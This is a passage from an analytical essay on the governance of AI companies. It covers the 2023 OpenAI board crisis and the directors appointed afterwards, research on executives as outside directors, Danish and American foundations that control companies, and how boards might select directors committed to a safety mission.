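Some people blame the directors' inexperience for their defeat. Sutskever said under oath that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and could not get clear reasons for it afterwards. It was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", he said (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Toner confirmed several of the review's criticisms, testifying that the directors had not heard Altman's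 or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files or consulted any investor (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

Experienced directors would probably have done some of this differently. They might have hired a law firm to investigate quietly before they voted, so that they had more to rely on than one executive's screenshots. They would surely have confirmed that the new chief executive, Murati, would support the decision. She had supplied much of the case against Altman but would not defend the decision to staff. Field quotes Toner as saying that Murati was watching which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would defend it.

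The board's difficulties began long before November. Toner and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and she testified that this did not surprise her because she "was used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of her claims, argues that the silence about ChatGPT would be clear misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule about what to report. Nobody has published such a rule. Altman says in his defence that OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a minor research release, built on a model that had been available for about eight months. A director who knew procedure might have insisted years earlier on a written list of events that management must report, and Altman would then have had to either inform the board or break a written rule.

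The secrecy, however, was deliberate. Toner has said the directors were sure that Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he suspected anything. Sutskever kept the memo from him for a similar reason. Even a veteran chair would have had to either surprise Microsoft or warn it and risk alerting Altman.

Toner and McCauley themselves blame incentives, concluding in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024) that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake in November 2023, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

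Microsoft's offer then removed most of the risk of threatening to leave. Before the offer, an engineer who expected to sell shares for $2 million would have risked both the job and the money by threatening to quit. After it, the engineer would keep the shares if the board gave in, and would have a job with the same colleagues if it did not. The more people signed, the less the shares of anyone who stayed loyal to the board would be worth, so even an employee who agreed with the directors had a reason to sign.

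Everyone who has offered an explanation has an interest in it. Toner and McCauley look better if nobody could have won. Nadella's company had invested billions in OpenAI, and blaming amateurs draws attention away from the pressure his offer created. Sutskever criticised a process he had helped to run, though he still owned shares in OpenAI when he testified.

The behaviour of Murati and Sutskever is better evidence, because a clearer public explanation could have told them little they did not already know. Murati had provided much of the evidence and Sutskever had written the memo, yet both signed the letter. Murati told Altman by text that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. If the two people who knew the case best abandoned it, a fuller statement would probably not have stopped the other 750 from signing. This suggests that people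 signed because of incentives, or at least because they feared the company would collapse. Sutskever denied that he was worried about his own shares.

OpenAI presumably has records that could further distinguish between the explanations. Nearly everyone signed in the end, so the order of the signatures would reveal more than the final list. If incentives drove the revolt, employees with the most shares should have signed earliest, and signatures should have jumped after Microsoft's offer. If the board's silence drove it, people who had heard the reasons should have held out longer than colleagues with similar shareholdings who hadn't. The full WilmerHale report might also show what the board's advisers recommended and whether the directors ignored them.

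No other company provides a close comparison, which would require an experienced board to have dismissed a popular founder while a rich rival offered to hire the entire staff. When the foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk overhauled the company's board in 2025, experienced people were behind the change, but no rich rival was offering to hire the staff.

On the present evidence, inexperience best explains why the board had so few allies on Friday, but its having to reverse its decision by Tuesday is better explained by incentives. More experienced directors might still have won better terms. The board obtained an outside review, and Altman stayed off the board until it ended, but better-prepared directors might also have kept a seat for someone whose main concern was safety.

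### The replacement directors

Taylor had been co-head of Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought the company. Summers had been US Treasury secretary. In March 2024 they and D'Angelo added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation and a director of Pfizer; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's chief lawyer and a director of Paramount; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart and sat on Shopify's board.

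Among them, the five had all four parts of business experience. None had worked on AI safety, and OpenAI did not appoint an AI safety researcher to the board until Kolter joined in August. In March the company announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. These are ordinary measures at a large company, and some of them would have helped the old board. An employee worried about the chief executive could have used a working hotline instead of passing screenshots to a colleague, who then sent the board a disappearing email.

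Investors and Altman both had some influence over the new board. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman in court about his conditions for returning, which included the old board's removal and Nadella's approval of a new one. According to Lopatto's courtroom notes, Nadella testified that Microsoft had suggested 14 people, of whom only Desmond-Hellmann joined the board, and only later. So Microsoft did not pick the board, but Altman and Nadella could reject an arrangement they disliked. In a text to Murati, Altman described the two of them telling D'Angelo that a proposed configuration "doesn't work".

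Investors trust people they expect to protect their money, so a safety director who halts a profitable model may lose that trust. A director's standing with investors is therefore most useful for a refusal that investors can be persuaded to accept, and the director may be able to rely on it only once or twice.

A director can also lose standing for reasons unrelated to the board's work. Fortune (2025) called Summers "a marquee appointment" to a board that badly needed credibility. He resigned in November 2025 after the release of emails between him and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Such a scandal would not have erased a director's knowledge of procedure, but Summers's value to OpenAI had rested largely on his reputation.

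### Executives as outside directors

Companies often assume that people who have run a business are good at overseeing one. The best-known test of this assumption is *Why do firms appoint CEOs as outside directors?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010). According to MBA Depot's summary, an earlier version of the paper covered more than 26,000 board appointments at listed American companies and identified 1,731 directors who were chief executives elsewhere.

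Share prices rose more when a company first appointed another company's chief executive to its board than when it appointed another kind of outside director. These chief executives had no measurable effect on the appointing company's operating performance, its decisions or its own chief executive's pay, except that performance fell after interlocked appointments, in which two companies' chief executives sit on each other's boards.

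Fahlenbrach and colleagues attribute the rise in share price to certification. A busy chief executive has a reputation to protect and can choose among boards, so accepting a seat signals to investors that the company is sound. Certification is a form of standing and doesn't require the director to do any oversight. It may partly explain why Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan appealed to Anthropic before the company sold shares to the public.

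The study has two limits as evidence about safety directors. Chief executives mostly joined large, established companies that were near their own and had similar financial policies and governance. Those companies may have needed little help, so an experienced executive could still be valuable on a young company's board during a crisis. The study also measured financial results, which might not show that a director had prevented one fatal accident in twenty years.

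Later research gives no strong reason to revise the finding. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Do Companies Appoint Tainted Executives as Outside Directors?* (2024) introduces a study of chief executives who obtained or kept outside board seats despite accounting scandals or other governance failures. Such appointments suggest companies sometimes value an executive's title or contacts more than a record of careful oversight.

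Kim, Fahlenbrach and Low found in *CEO networks and the labor market for directors* that directors are more likely to gain other board seats at companies where their chief executive has connections, but that this does not make them beholden to the executive. The finding is somewhat reassuring, but the study concerns ordinary companies, where a director has fewer occasions to refuse a chief executive something as valuable as the release of a model.

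All this research treats "chief executive" as a single qualification. No study has compared directors who know board procedure with directors who have run large companies, or either group with people who have managed a crisis. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors most obviously lacked standing and knowledge of board procedure. One of them, D'Angelo, had been running a company for years, but his experience did not make up for those gaps.

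### Habits of profit-seeking

The main objection to business experience is that it comes with a habit of putting profit first. A person who has spent thirty years meeting quarterly targets may see a delayed product as a failure before asking the reason for the delay. Wishnick makes this argument about bank risk managers. In Glenn's hospital study, executive teams without doctors responded more strongly to financial penalties than teams that included doctors. But neither Wishnick nor Glenn followed people who moved from a business to a body with a safety mandate, so how long the habit lasts is unknown.

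OpenAI offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. D'Angelo and Seligman, who both come from business, sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Kolter says has twice formally requested a delay. The committee does not publish its votes, so either may have opposed the requests, but their presence did not prevent the committee from making them.

Defenders of business experience reply that a director must know what a safety measure costs. Executives who oppose a delay will usually estimate its cost, and directors who cannot check the estimate may accept one that is much too high. Suppose management says a 30-day delay would cost $300 million, the sales it expects from a new model in that time. A director who has run a subscription business would ask how much of that would come from customers who would keep paying for the older model during the delay. If the answer is $240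 million, the delay costs $60 million.

Under the memorandum with California, OpenAI's directors may not count even the $60 million as a reason to release the model. The calculation is still useful to them because staff and investors will resist a $60 million delay less than one they believe costs five times as much. It also helps the directors choose between measures that protect the public equally well. If a launch limited to a thousand closely monitored customers would be as safe as a month's delay, and cheaper, choosing it preserves goodwill that the board may need for its next refusal.

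A finance department can do this arithmetic, but it usually answers to the chief executive whose product is at stake. The director contributes by noticing that the $300 million includes sales the company would have made anyway. A retired finance chief could do that without being famous or ever having run a company.

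## Trustees of foundations that control companies

OpenAI's arrangement, in which a nonprofit holds the controlling votes in a business, is unusual in technology but has a long history in other industries. A Danish brewer left his company to a foundation in the 1880s, and many other Danish founders have done something similar. The foundation often holds shares with extra votes, so other investors can own most of the company without controlling it. The dividends it receives pay for research, a school or some other charitable purpose.

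Nobody owns a foundation that controls a company. The company's other shareholders cannot vote out the foundation's trustees, and the public authority that supervises the foundation mostly steps in when trustees break the law or the founder's rules. A badly chosen trustee can therefore do harm for a long time. The three foundations below have made very different choices about trustees' qualifications.

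| Foundation | Company | Who chooses the trustees | Backgrounds sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg Foundation | Carlsberg, a brewer | The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, from its own members | Three natural scientists and two scholars from the humanities or social sciences |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Novo Nordisk, a drug company, and Novonesis, a biotechnology company | The sitting trustees; employees elect some members separately | Two people from medicine or science, two with experience of the companies, two from business outside them |
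| Hershey Trust | The Hershey Company, a chocolate maker | The sitting trustees, after telling Pennsylvania's attorney general | Since 1994, experience in education and child development, among other things |

### Scholars at Carlsberg

J.C. Jacobsen, who founded the Carlsberg brewery, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to choose its board. His letter, quoted in the foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024), asked for people "with scientific insight and capability". He thought the Academy was the only institution in Denmark free of "non-scientific motives and influences". The foundation's only task then was to run a laboratory. The foundation took over the brewery after Jacobsen died in 1887, so a board designed to oversee scientists came to control an industrial company.

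The Carlsberg Foundation's charter requires the trustees to keep at least 51% of the votes in Carlsberg. They must use their influence to perfect the brewing of beer "regardless of immediate profit". They serve five-year terms, which the Academy can renew, and recent appointees must leave at 70 or after 15 years.

Under the statutes of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters (2022), candidates explain in writing why they are standing and answer members' questions at a meeting. The members vote by secret ballot at least two weeks later. About 375 of the Academy's roughly 500 members are eligible, though the age limit excludes some of these. The Academy admits people for their scholarship, so someone who has run a company can become a trustee only if they are also a distinguished academic.

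This method largely removes a trustee's tie to the appointer, because neither the company's chief executive nor the sitting trustees choose who joins. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, must consult the chief executive about their successors. But the Academy is not entirely independent of the foundation, because the trustees decide the size of its annual grant and the Academy approves the trustees' pay.

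The Carlsberg Foundation (2025) also has rules about ties within a field, which Nasdaq's tests largely don't cover. A trustee may have to leave the room if a grant applicant is a recent co-author, or because of "close friendship or enmity (personal or scientific)". Danish scholars know one another about as well as AI researchers do, so the rule shows that a small field can regulate conflicts of interest that arise from friendship. It works partly because the foundation makes many grants, so a trustee who misses one decision can vote on the next, whereas a safety committee may make only a few important decisions a year.

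From 1970 all five trustees of the Carlsberg Foundation automatically joined Carlsberg's board, although the charter did not require it. The Carlsberg Foundation (2021) announced that only two would serve from 2023. Flemming Besenbacher, a professor who chaired both boards at the time, said that a modern international company's board needed "industry knowledge and global business experience". The two trustees now sit with six independent directors from international business and five directors elected by employees (Carlsberg Foundation, *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S*, 2024).

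The trustees were well qualified to judge research grants and the brewery's laboratory, but much less qualified to judge acquisitions or marketing. They have delegated most commercial oversight to the business directors and kept the power to choose those directors. At the end of 2020, the foundation held 29% of the company's capital but 75% of the votes.

The foundation's decision to give up three seats is the best evidence that scholarship was a poor qualification for overseeing the business. This evidence is limited because the foundation made the change after what it considered a resilient year and did not blame the scholars for any failure. Some scholars also know business well. Majken Schultz, who became the foundation's chair in 2022, is a business school professor who had served on several companies' boards.

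The arrangement still gives trustees a financial reason to value a seat at the brewer. According to the Carlsberg Foundation's *The board's work* (2026), trustees earned 1.69 million kroner in 2025 for their work at the company. That is an average of 845,000 kroner for each of two people, compared with a basic fee of 486,000 for serving on the foundation's board. The trustees decide among themselves who gets the second company seat.

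In Denmark, the Committee on Foundation Governance's *Recommendations on foundation* (2020) advises that most of a foundation's trustees should stay off the boards of the companies it controls, except for a wholly owned holding company. The Carlsberg Foundation meets this standard, with two of its five trustees on the brewer's board. The OpenAI Foundation would not meet it, because nine of its eleven trustees also sit on the board of the company it controls.

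### A former chief executive at Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* require it to provide "a stable basis" for the companies' commercial and research activities and to support science, medicine and humanitarian causes. At least two trustees must have a medical or scientific background, including at least one from medicine. The foundation's *FAQ* adds requirements about business experience and states that a majority of the trustees not elected by employees should be independent.

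These rules resemble the bank regulators' test of collective suitability because they assign different kinds of knowledge to different seats. The current trustees include a cardiologist, a synthetic biologist and a former technology executive. The chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016.

In 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. In May it announced that its chief executive would leave after its share price fell more than 53%, according to Redacción Médica's *Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen deja la presidencia de Novo Nordisk* (2025). The foundation that controls the company then disagreed with its board about how much of the board to replace. The directors said they had proposed adding a few new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according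 to a statement reported by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Fortune (2025) called it a dispute over the pace of change.

The foundation controlled a majority of the votes, so the directors gave way. On 21 October they called a shareholders' meeting for 14 November, at which the chair, Helge Lund, and six others stepped down (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Of the eight directors shareholders had elected, only Kasim Kutay stayed. He runs Novo Holdings, the foundation's investment company. Shareholders elected four new directors, with Sørensen as chair.

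Sørensen's experience clearly helped the foundation act. He knew the company and the industry well enough to dispute the directors' view of what had gone wrong, and the foundation had people ready to replace them. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they had neither investors' support nor a chief executive who would defend their decision. The foundation also had an easier task, because it was trying to restore a company's commercial success, which staff and other shareholders wanted too.

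Sørensen became chair of Novo Nordisk even though the foundation's own principles call for an independent chair there. The foundation describes his appointment as a temporary exception, justified by the need for "deep experience from the company". He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings so that he would not lead all three levels of the group. But in September 2026 he still chaired both the foundation and the drug company, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Board* page classed him as non-independent. After the November meeting, only two of the company's five shareholder-elected directors were independent, although Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* report said the board intended to have at least four after the next annual meeting.

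If the company does badly under Sørensen, the other trustees will have to judge their own chair. He must leave the room when they discuss his position, and any of them can propose a replacement at the yearly election. These rules help, but trustees who learned most of what they know about the company from Sørensen may find it hard to use them. Sørensen also hired or promoted many of the company's senior people when he ran it, which gives him useful knowledge of them but may make him judge them too leniently or too harshly.

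The financial results since then have been fairly good. Novo Nordisk's *Novo raises full-year outlook on continued GLP-1 momentum*, from November 2026, reports that adjusted operating profit rose by 27% in the third quarter at constant exchange rates. Unadjusted operating profit fell by 9%, mainly because the company wrote down an experimental drug and some manufacturing assets. Much of the improvement in the outlook came from a pill version of Wegovy. Because a new drug takes years to develop, the new board can take credit only for selling the pill.

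The company's management has also changed a great deal. In November 2026 the finance chief announced his departure after 27 years, becoming the eighth senior executive to leave or say they would leave since spring 2025 (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, 2026). It is too early to know whether so much turnover has helped, and the former board's slower plan might have worked as well.

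### The attorney general and the Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust Company manages a large endowment for the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for poor children in Pennsylvania, and controls most of the votes in the Hershey Company. The trustees oversee the school and its endowment, and they leave the chocolate business to the company's managers.

Pennsylvania's elected attorney general supervises its charities. In 1994, under pressure from the state, the trust announced term limits and new criteria for its trustees, including experience in education and child development. These are sensible qualifications for people who run a school for disadvantaged children. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New PA Attorney General Must Put an End to Hershey Trust Scandals*, an opinion article written long afterwards, no trustee yet had them.

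In 2006 the Hershey trust paid $12 million, an inflated price, for a golf club that was losing money, The Washington Times (2016) reported. The sellers included several dozen local investors, including the Hershey Company's chief executive at the time. After an inquiry, the trust agreed to limits on pay and new rules on conflicts of interest. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* describes one rule that banned trustees and their families from giving money to candidates for attorney general or for the local court that supervises trusts. The state evidently worried that trustees could use donations to win favour with the officials who supervised them.

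By February 2016 the attorney general's office believed that the trust had broken the agreement, and it demanded that three trustees leave. Payments to the board had reached $6.9 million in three years, according to Daily Herald (2016). That July the two sides signed a new agreement, whose terms appear in Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*:

- Five trustees would leave by the end of 2017, and the board would try to grow from ten members to thirteen.
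- Trustees would serve one-year terms, normally for no more than ten years, and could not be re-elected in the year they turned 75 or later.
- The trust company would pay each director at most $110,000 a year, with increases for inflation.
- The trust would give the attorney general 30 days' written notice before appointing anyone.

These terms cover trustees' conduct and length of service but do not require a particular background. Instead, the attorney general gained a chance to review each candidate. When the Milton Hershey School (2017) announced new trustees the following March, it said it had sent their qualifications to the attorney general's office, which had no objection. One new trustee had degrees in economics and business and advised a university programme in finance.

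A trustee's background could affect the trust's largest decision, whether to sell the company. In 2016 the Hershey Company rejected a $23 billion offer from its rival Mondelez. Bill Brill, a former member of the school's alumni board, told Fortune (2016) that he would expect trustees from finance to at least pursue a very good offer. They could argue that a school should not depend so heavily on one chocolate company. A trustee from education might instead ask whether a school that was already very rich could spend the extra money well.

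Expertise in child development would not have stopped anyone from flying first class at the trust's expense. It might have helped with the golf club, because a trustee who thought mainly about the pupils would have had reason to ask how they would benefit. But a trustee without that expertise could have asked the same question, so the missing qualification at Hershey seems to have been a willingness to put the school first.

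The notice period would be the easiest part of the agreement for other supervisors to copy. It is much less thorough than the European Central Bank's examination of bank directors, but it requires a board to write down why a candidate is suitable and show its reasons to someone who can object. California's attorney general, who already has an agreement with the OpenAI Foundation, could ask for the same notice before the foundation fills a seat on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The notice would be of limited use unless someone on the attorney general's staff could assess a candidate's knowledge of AI or risk.

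### Research on Danish industrial foundations

Denmark has enough of these foundations for researchers to study them as a group. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has done much of this work. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and three colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies kept the same owner for longer, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

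Foundations may explain only part of this survival. Many companies disappear from the records because a rival buys them, and a foundation's charter often prevents a sale. Founders are also more likely to give a foundation a company that is already doing well. The low turnover of managers could reflect patience or weak oversight. Novo Nordisk's foundation, which replaced nearly the whole board within a month, is an exception to the usual pattern.

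Earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as investor-owned ones, which surprised economists who expected trustees with no money at stake to be lax. Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen tried to explain this result in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), a study of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how clearly a foundation's structure separates its trustees from the running of the company. Companies with more distance performed better financially.

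Hansmann and Thomsen attribute the result to distance, which lets trustees judge the company as an owner would, while trustees who also help manage it end up defending their own decisions. The result supports Carlsberg's decision to take three of its scholars off the brewer's board, but it is only an association, and larger or better-run companies may be more likely to have separate boards.

It is also unclear what the finding implies for a safety mandate, because the outcome measured was profit. Distance may make trustees more willing to overrule managers on safety too. But it also gives them less contact with the staff who notice problems first, which matters more when the danger does not appear in the accounts. Observer rights like Kolter's and Christiano's reduce that drawback.

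Neither study compared scholars with executives as trustees, so nobody knows whether Carlsberg or Novo Nordisk has made the better choice. Foundations seem to be leaving that choice more to their sitting trustees. Among 118 Danish industrial foundations, charters that let the board elect its own members became more common between 2010 and 2014.

All three foundations protect long-term ownership or a charity, and none exists to protect the public from a dangerous product. Novo Nordisk's medicines can harm patients, but drug regulators decide whether they are safe enough to sell. Carlsberg's charter comes closest to a safety mandate because it puts the quality of the beer ahead of immediate profit. But good beer usually helps a brewer earn more in the long run, so the trustees can follow the founder's wishes and still expect the company to prosper. If a director stops an AI model, the company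 may never recover the income it gives up.

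## Commitment to the mission

Directors will permanently give up a company's income only if they care enough about what they are protecting. Commitment to the mission means being willing to accept losses, whether the company loses sales or the director loses friends and gets fewer invitations to join boards.

Committed and indifferent directors vote alike when safety and profit favor the same decision, so ordinary board meetings reveal little about who is committed. The Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

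### An indifferent expert and a devoted believer

An independent director has no interests that conflict with the mission, but independence doesn't give the director a reason to pursue it. Competence (here, technical knowledge and risk expertise) lets a director work out what the mission requires. Two hypothetical directors show how a person can have some of these qualities without the others.

One hypothetical director is a retired statistician who owns no shares, knows nobody in the industry and understands why 200 clean tests prove little. She joined the safety committee because the work sounded interesting. When management asks for approval on thin evidence, she points out the gap but drops the matter when she sees that the chief executive is annoyed. Neither a conflict-of-interest rule nor an examination in the subject would have kept her off the board.

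The other director is a philanthropist who has given half his savings to AI safety research. He is convinced that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. He therefore treats a worrying test result as a reason to hurry and votes for release, because he believes a rival's model would be worse. He would give up his seat for the mission, but he has misjudged what the mission requires.

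Anthropic's trustees and directors could face a decision much like his. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust must both approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make much of the risk unavoidable. An indifferent trustee may accept this argument because it is convenient, and a devoted one may accept it because they sincerely believe it. To reject it, a trustee must care about the outcome and notice that the argument could excuse almost any release in a crowded market.

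The breadth of the mission adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress under five headings, which include solving the technical problems of AI safety and expanding "prosperity and human flourishing". A director who cares most about curing disease may want a model released months before a director who cares most about keeping AI under human control, though both are committed to the mission. Whoever appoints a director with a safety mandate should therefore ask what a candidate would give up for safety, as well as whether the candidate supports the mission as a whole.

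### Why so much depends on what directors want

Public benefit corporation (PBC) law requires directors to balance several interests, but after *Drakes Landing* an informed, disinterested board has wide freedom in how it does so. Few people can challenge the result. Outsiders cannot sue, even if they are the people the company promised to help (Dammann 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). For example, if a charter names economic development in a particular city as the public benefit, the city cannot sue when the company neglects that goal.

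Shareholders of a listed PBC can sue if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. The $2 million threshold is low for a large company, but shareholders seldom have a reason to sue, because neglecting the public benefit often costs them nothing and may raise the share price. The model law that the nonprofit B Lab drafted for other states has similar limits. It allows claims about the public benefit only in a special proceeding, and the company never has to pay damages for failing to provide it.

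Anthropic's trust agreement sets a much higher threshold. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce it only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year and throughout the lawsuit. At a company worth more than a trillion dollars, only a few very large investors could do that. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement.

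In Ortutay's article, experts say that Anthropic also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The Trust elects three directors outright, but its majority on the board depends on a fourth seat, which could break a tie. Its nominee for that seat needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

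Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees was a gamble on character, and the same is true of the directors and founders. Anthropic defends the founders' voting power on grounds of character, which implies that power should go to the people who care most about the mission. KSL reported that the company's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

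Each founder also has a holding worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). They have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, so a founder with $20 billion would keep about $4 billion. The promise reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but a higher price would also mean more money for the causes they support.

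The argument for requiring commitment is that the law permits directors to put safety first but almost no outsider can make them, so the outcome depends on what the directors want. Yet Anthropic describes its trustees to investors as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and does not mention commitment. The omission could be an oversight, but it may be sensible, because if nobody can tell who is committed, a company that asks for commitment will mostly get people who are good at sounding committed.

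### Looking for commitment in advance

An appointing body can look for four kinds of evidence in a candidate's past.

| Evidence | How someone could fake it | How an appointing body could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Past sacrifices | Give an amount that is small for a rich person and buys a good reputation | Mistake strong conviction for good judgement |
| Recorded dissent | Object only once the outcome is settled | Choose a person who disagrees with everyone |
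| Resignations | Leave for a better job and cite principle | Overlook people who stayed and fought |
| Published views | Write what the appointing body hopes to read | Overlook people whose jobs required silence |

Sacrifices are the most informative evidence of commitment, provided they were large for the person who made them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he could not have counted on that. Reed Hastings's $50 million gift to Bowdoin College was far larger than most people could give, but it would be 1% of the wealth of someone with $5 billion.

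Even a large sacrifice can be misleading evidence of commitment. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised to give away nearly all his fortune and donated large sums, but in 2023 a jury convicted him of stealing billions from his customers.

Dissent is harder to assess because boards keep their minutes private. The best public example among the recent appointments is Stubbs's record in physics. Scientists whose dissent proves right can win prizes, as Stubbs's team did, but a director who delays a model may never learn whether the delay was necessary. An appointing body could ask former colleagues about a time when the candidate objected, was overruled and raised the matter again.

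Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had come to matter less at the company than new products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Nothing suggests that he was insincere, but his resignation would be stronger evidence of commitment if a rival had not been ready to hire him. A safety director also needs to be willing to stay and vote no, because someone who resigns at the first defeat may be replaced by someone easier to persuade.

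Most published statements are weak evidence of commitment. When Bernanke joined the Trust, he promised to "contribute in any way I can to this critical mission", according to Anthropic. Stubbs told Kahn that as a grandfather he wanted AI to benefit humanity in the long term. Both men may well mean it, but a new trustee who did not would say something similar. Christiano's statement is better evidence because it criticised the industry, including the company he was joining. Views that a candidate published years ago, when they drew ridicule and did not lead to job offers, are better evidence still.

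A hypothetical example shows how a past sacrifice can be better evidence of commitment than a statement in an interview. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are truly committed. All 20 profess commitment in an interview, but so do 72 of the other 80. Only 22% of those who profess commitment have it, so the interview is barely better than choosing at random. Now suppose that ten of the committed candidates once gave up a job or a large sum for a public purpose, and that four of the others did the same for private reasons. A candidate chosen from these 14 has a 71% chance of being committed. If candidates learn that such sacrifices win seats, and the number of uncommitted candidates who can point to one rises from four to 20, the chance falls to 33%.

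The sacrifice test also misses the ten committed people who never had reason to make a sacrifice. They probably include younger candidates and people who worked for organisations that behaved well.

A test about future decisions would give these people a chance. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay. An appointing body could show candidates such an estimate alongside some ambiguous safety results, and ask what further finding would make them insist on the delay. Candidates can rehearse an answer to this too, but if the answer is specific and written down, the other directors can remind them of it later.

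### Effective altruists and the board of one mind

Choosing directors for their beliefs may produce a board whose members all think alike. The people who judge whether a candidate believes in the mission are usually believers themselves, and they will recognise commitment most easily in someone who talks as they do. Sarah Kreps made a related point to Ortutay about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, saying that someone immersed in a place where people think their work benefits humanity might not ask the right questions about what public benefit is.

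Much of this dispute has been about effective altruism. Two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had ties to the movement. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, and McCauley had served on the British board of Effective Ventures, one of its main organisations. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism and warned that it could delay the benefits of AI. Critics argue that people who think humanity's survival is at stake will discount ordinary obligations to staff and investors. Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission seemed to confirm this.

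The events of 2023 are poor evidence for the charge. Only two of the six directors had close ties to the movement, and they needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo to dismiss anyone. The outside review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. Toner's remark was a defensible reading of her duty to the mission.

The FTX case is stronger evidence for the critics. Prominent effective altruists accepted Bankman-Fried's money and worked closely with him until his exchange collapsed in 2022. They probably trusted him partly because he talked about doing good the way they did. Directors who believe in a mission could make the same mistake with a chief executive who talks about it as they do.

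Anthropic's first trustees included Robinson and Shah, who had been managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the effective altruism movement. The Trust later turned to people from other fields. This makes it less likely that the board will all think alike, but it raises the opposite worry, that a board without believers in the mission will drift from it.

Boards drift from a safety mission through decisions that each seem reasonable. Suppose a board accepts safeguards 10% weaker than the last at each of eight releases, always for a good commercial reason. After the eighth, the safeguards have 43% of their original strength (0.9^8), though no director voted to halve them. A director committed to the mission is more likely to remember the original safeguards and object that they have been weakened.

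OpenAI's experience in 2024 is consistent with this. The company disbanded Leike's team in May, before Kolter joined the new board with expertise in AI safety. The public doesn't know whether the board discussed the decision or whether a director who believed in the mission would have changed it.

Both worries are somewhat weaker if appointing bodies judge candidates' commitment to safety separately from their beliefs about AI risk. A drug regulator who withdrew a profitable medicine and an engineer who refused to sign off an unsafe bridge have both put the public first when it was hard to do so, but they may disagree completely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A board with both would have members who are willing to say no but don't share a single theory of when they should.

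### The benefit director

Some states reserve a board seat for someone who monitors whether the company pursues its public purpose. Under the Maine Statutes (2026), the board of a publicly traded benefit corporation, the equivalent of a Delaware PBC, must include a benefit director. Other benefit corporations may have one. The director must be independent and write a yearly compliance statement for the company's report to shareholders. Under the model law that Maine and other states adapted, the statement gives the director's opinion on whether the company pursued its public benefit and describes any failure to do so. The Vermont Legislature created a similar role in a law that took effect in 2011. *Embedding Purpose*, a law firm's argument for independent "impact directors" on the boards of social enterprises, cites New Jersey's law of the same year as another early example.

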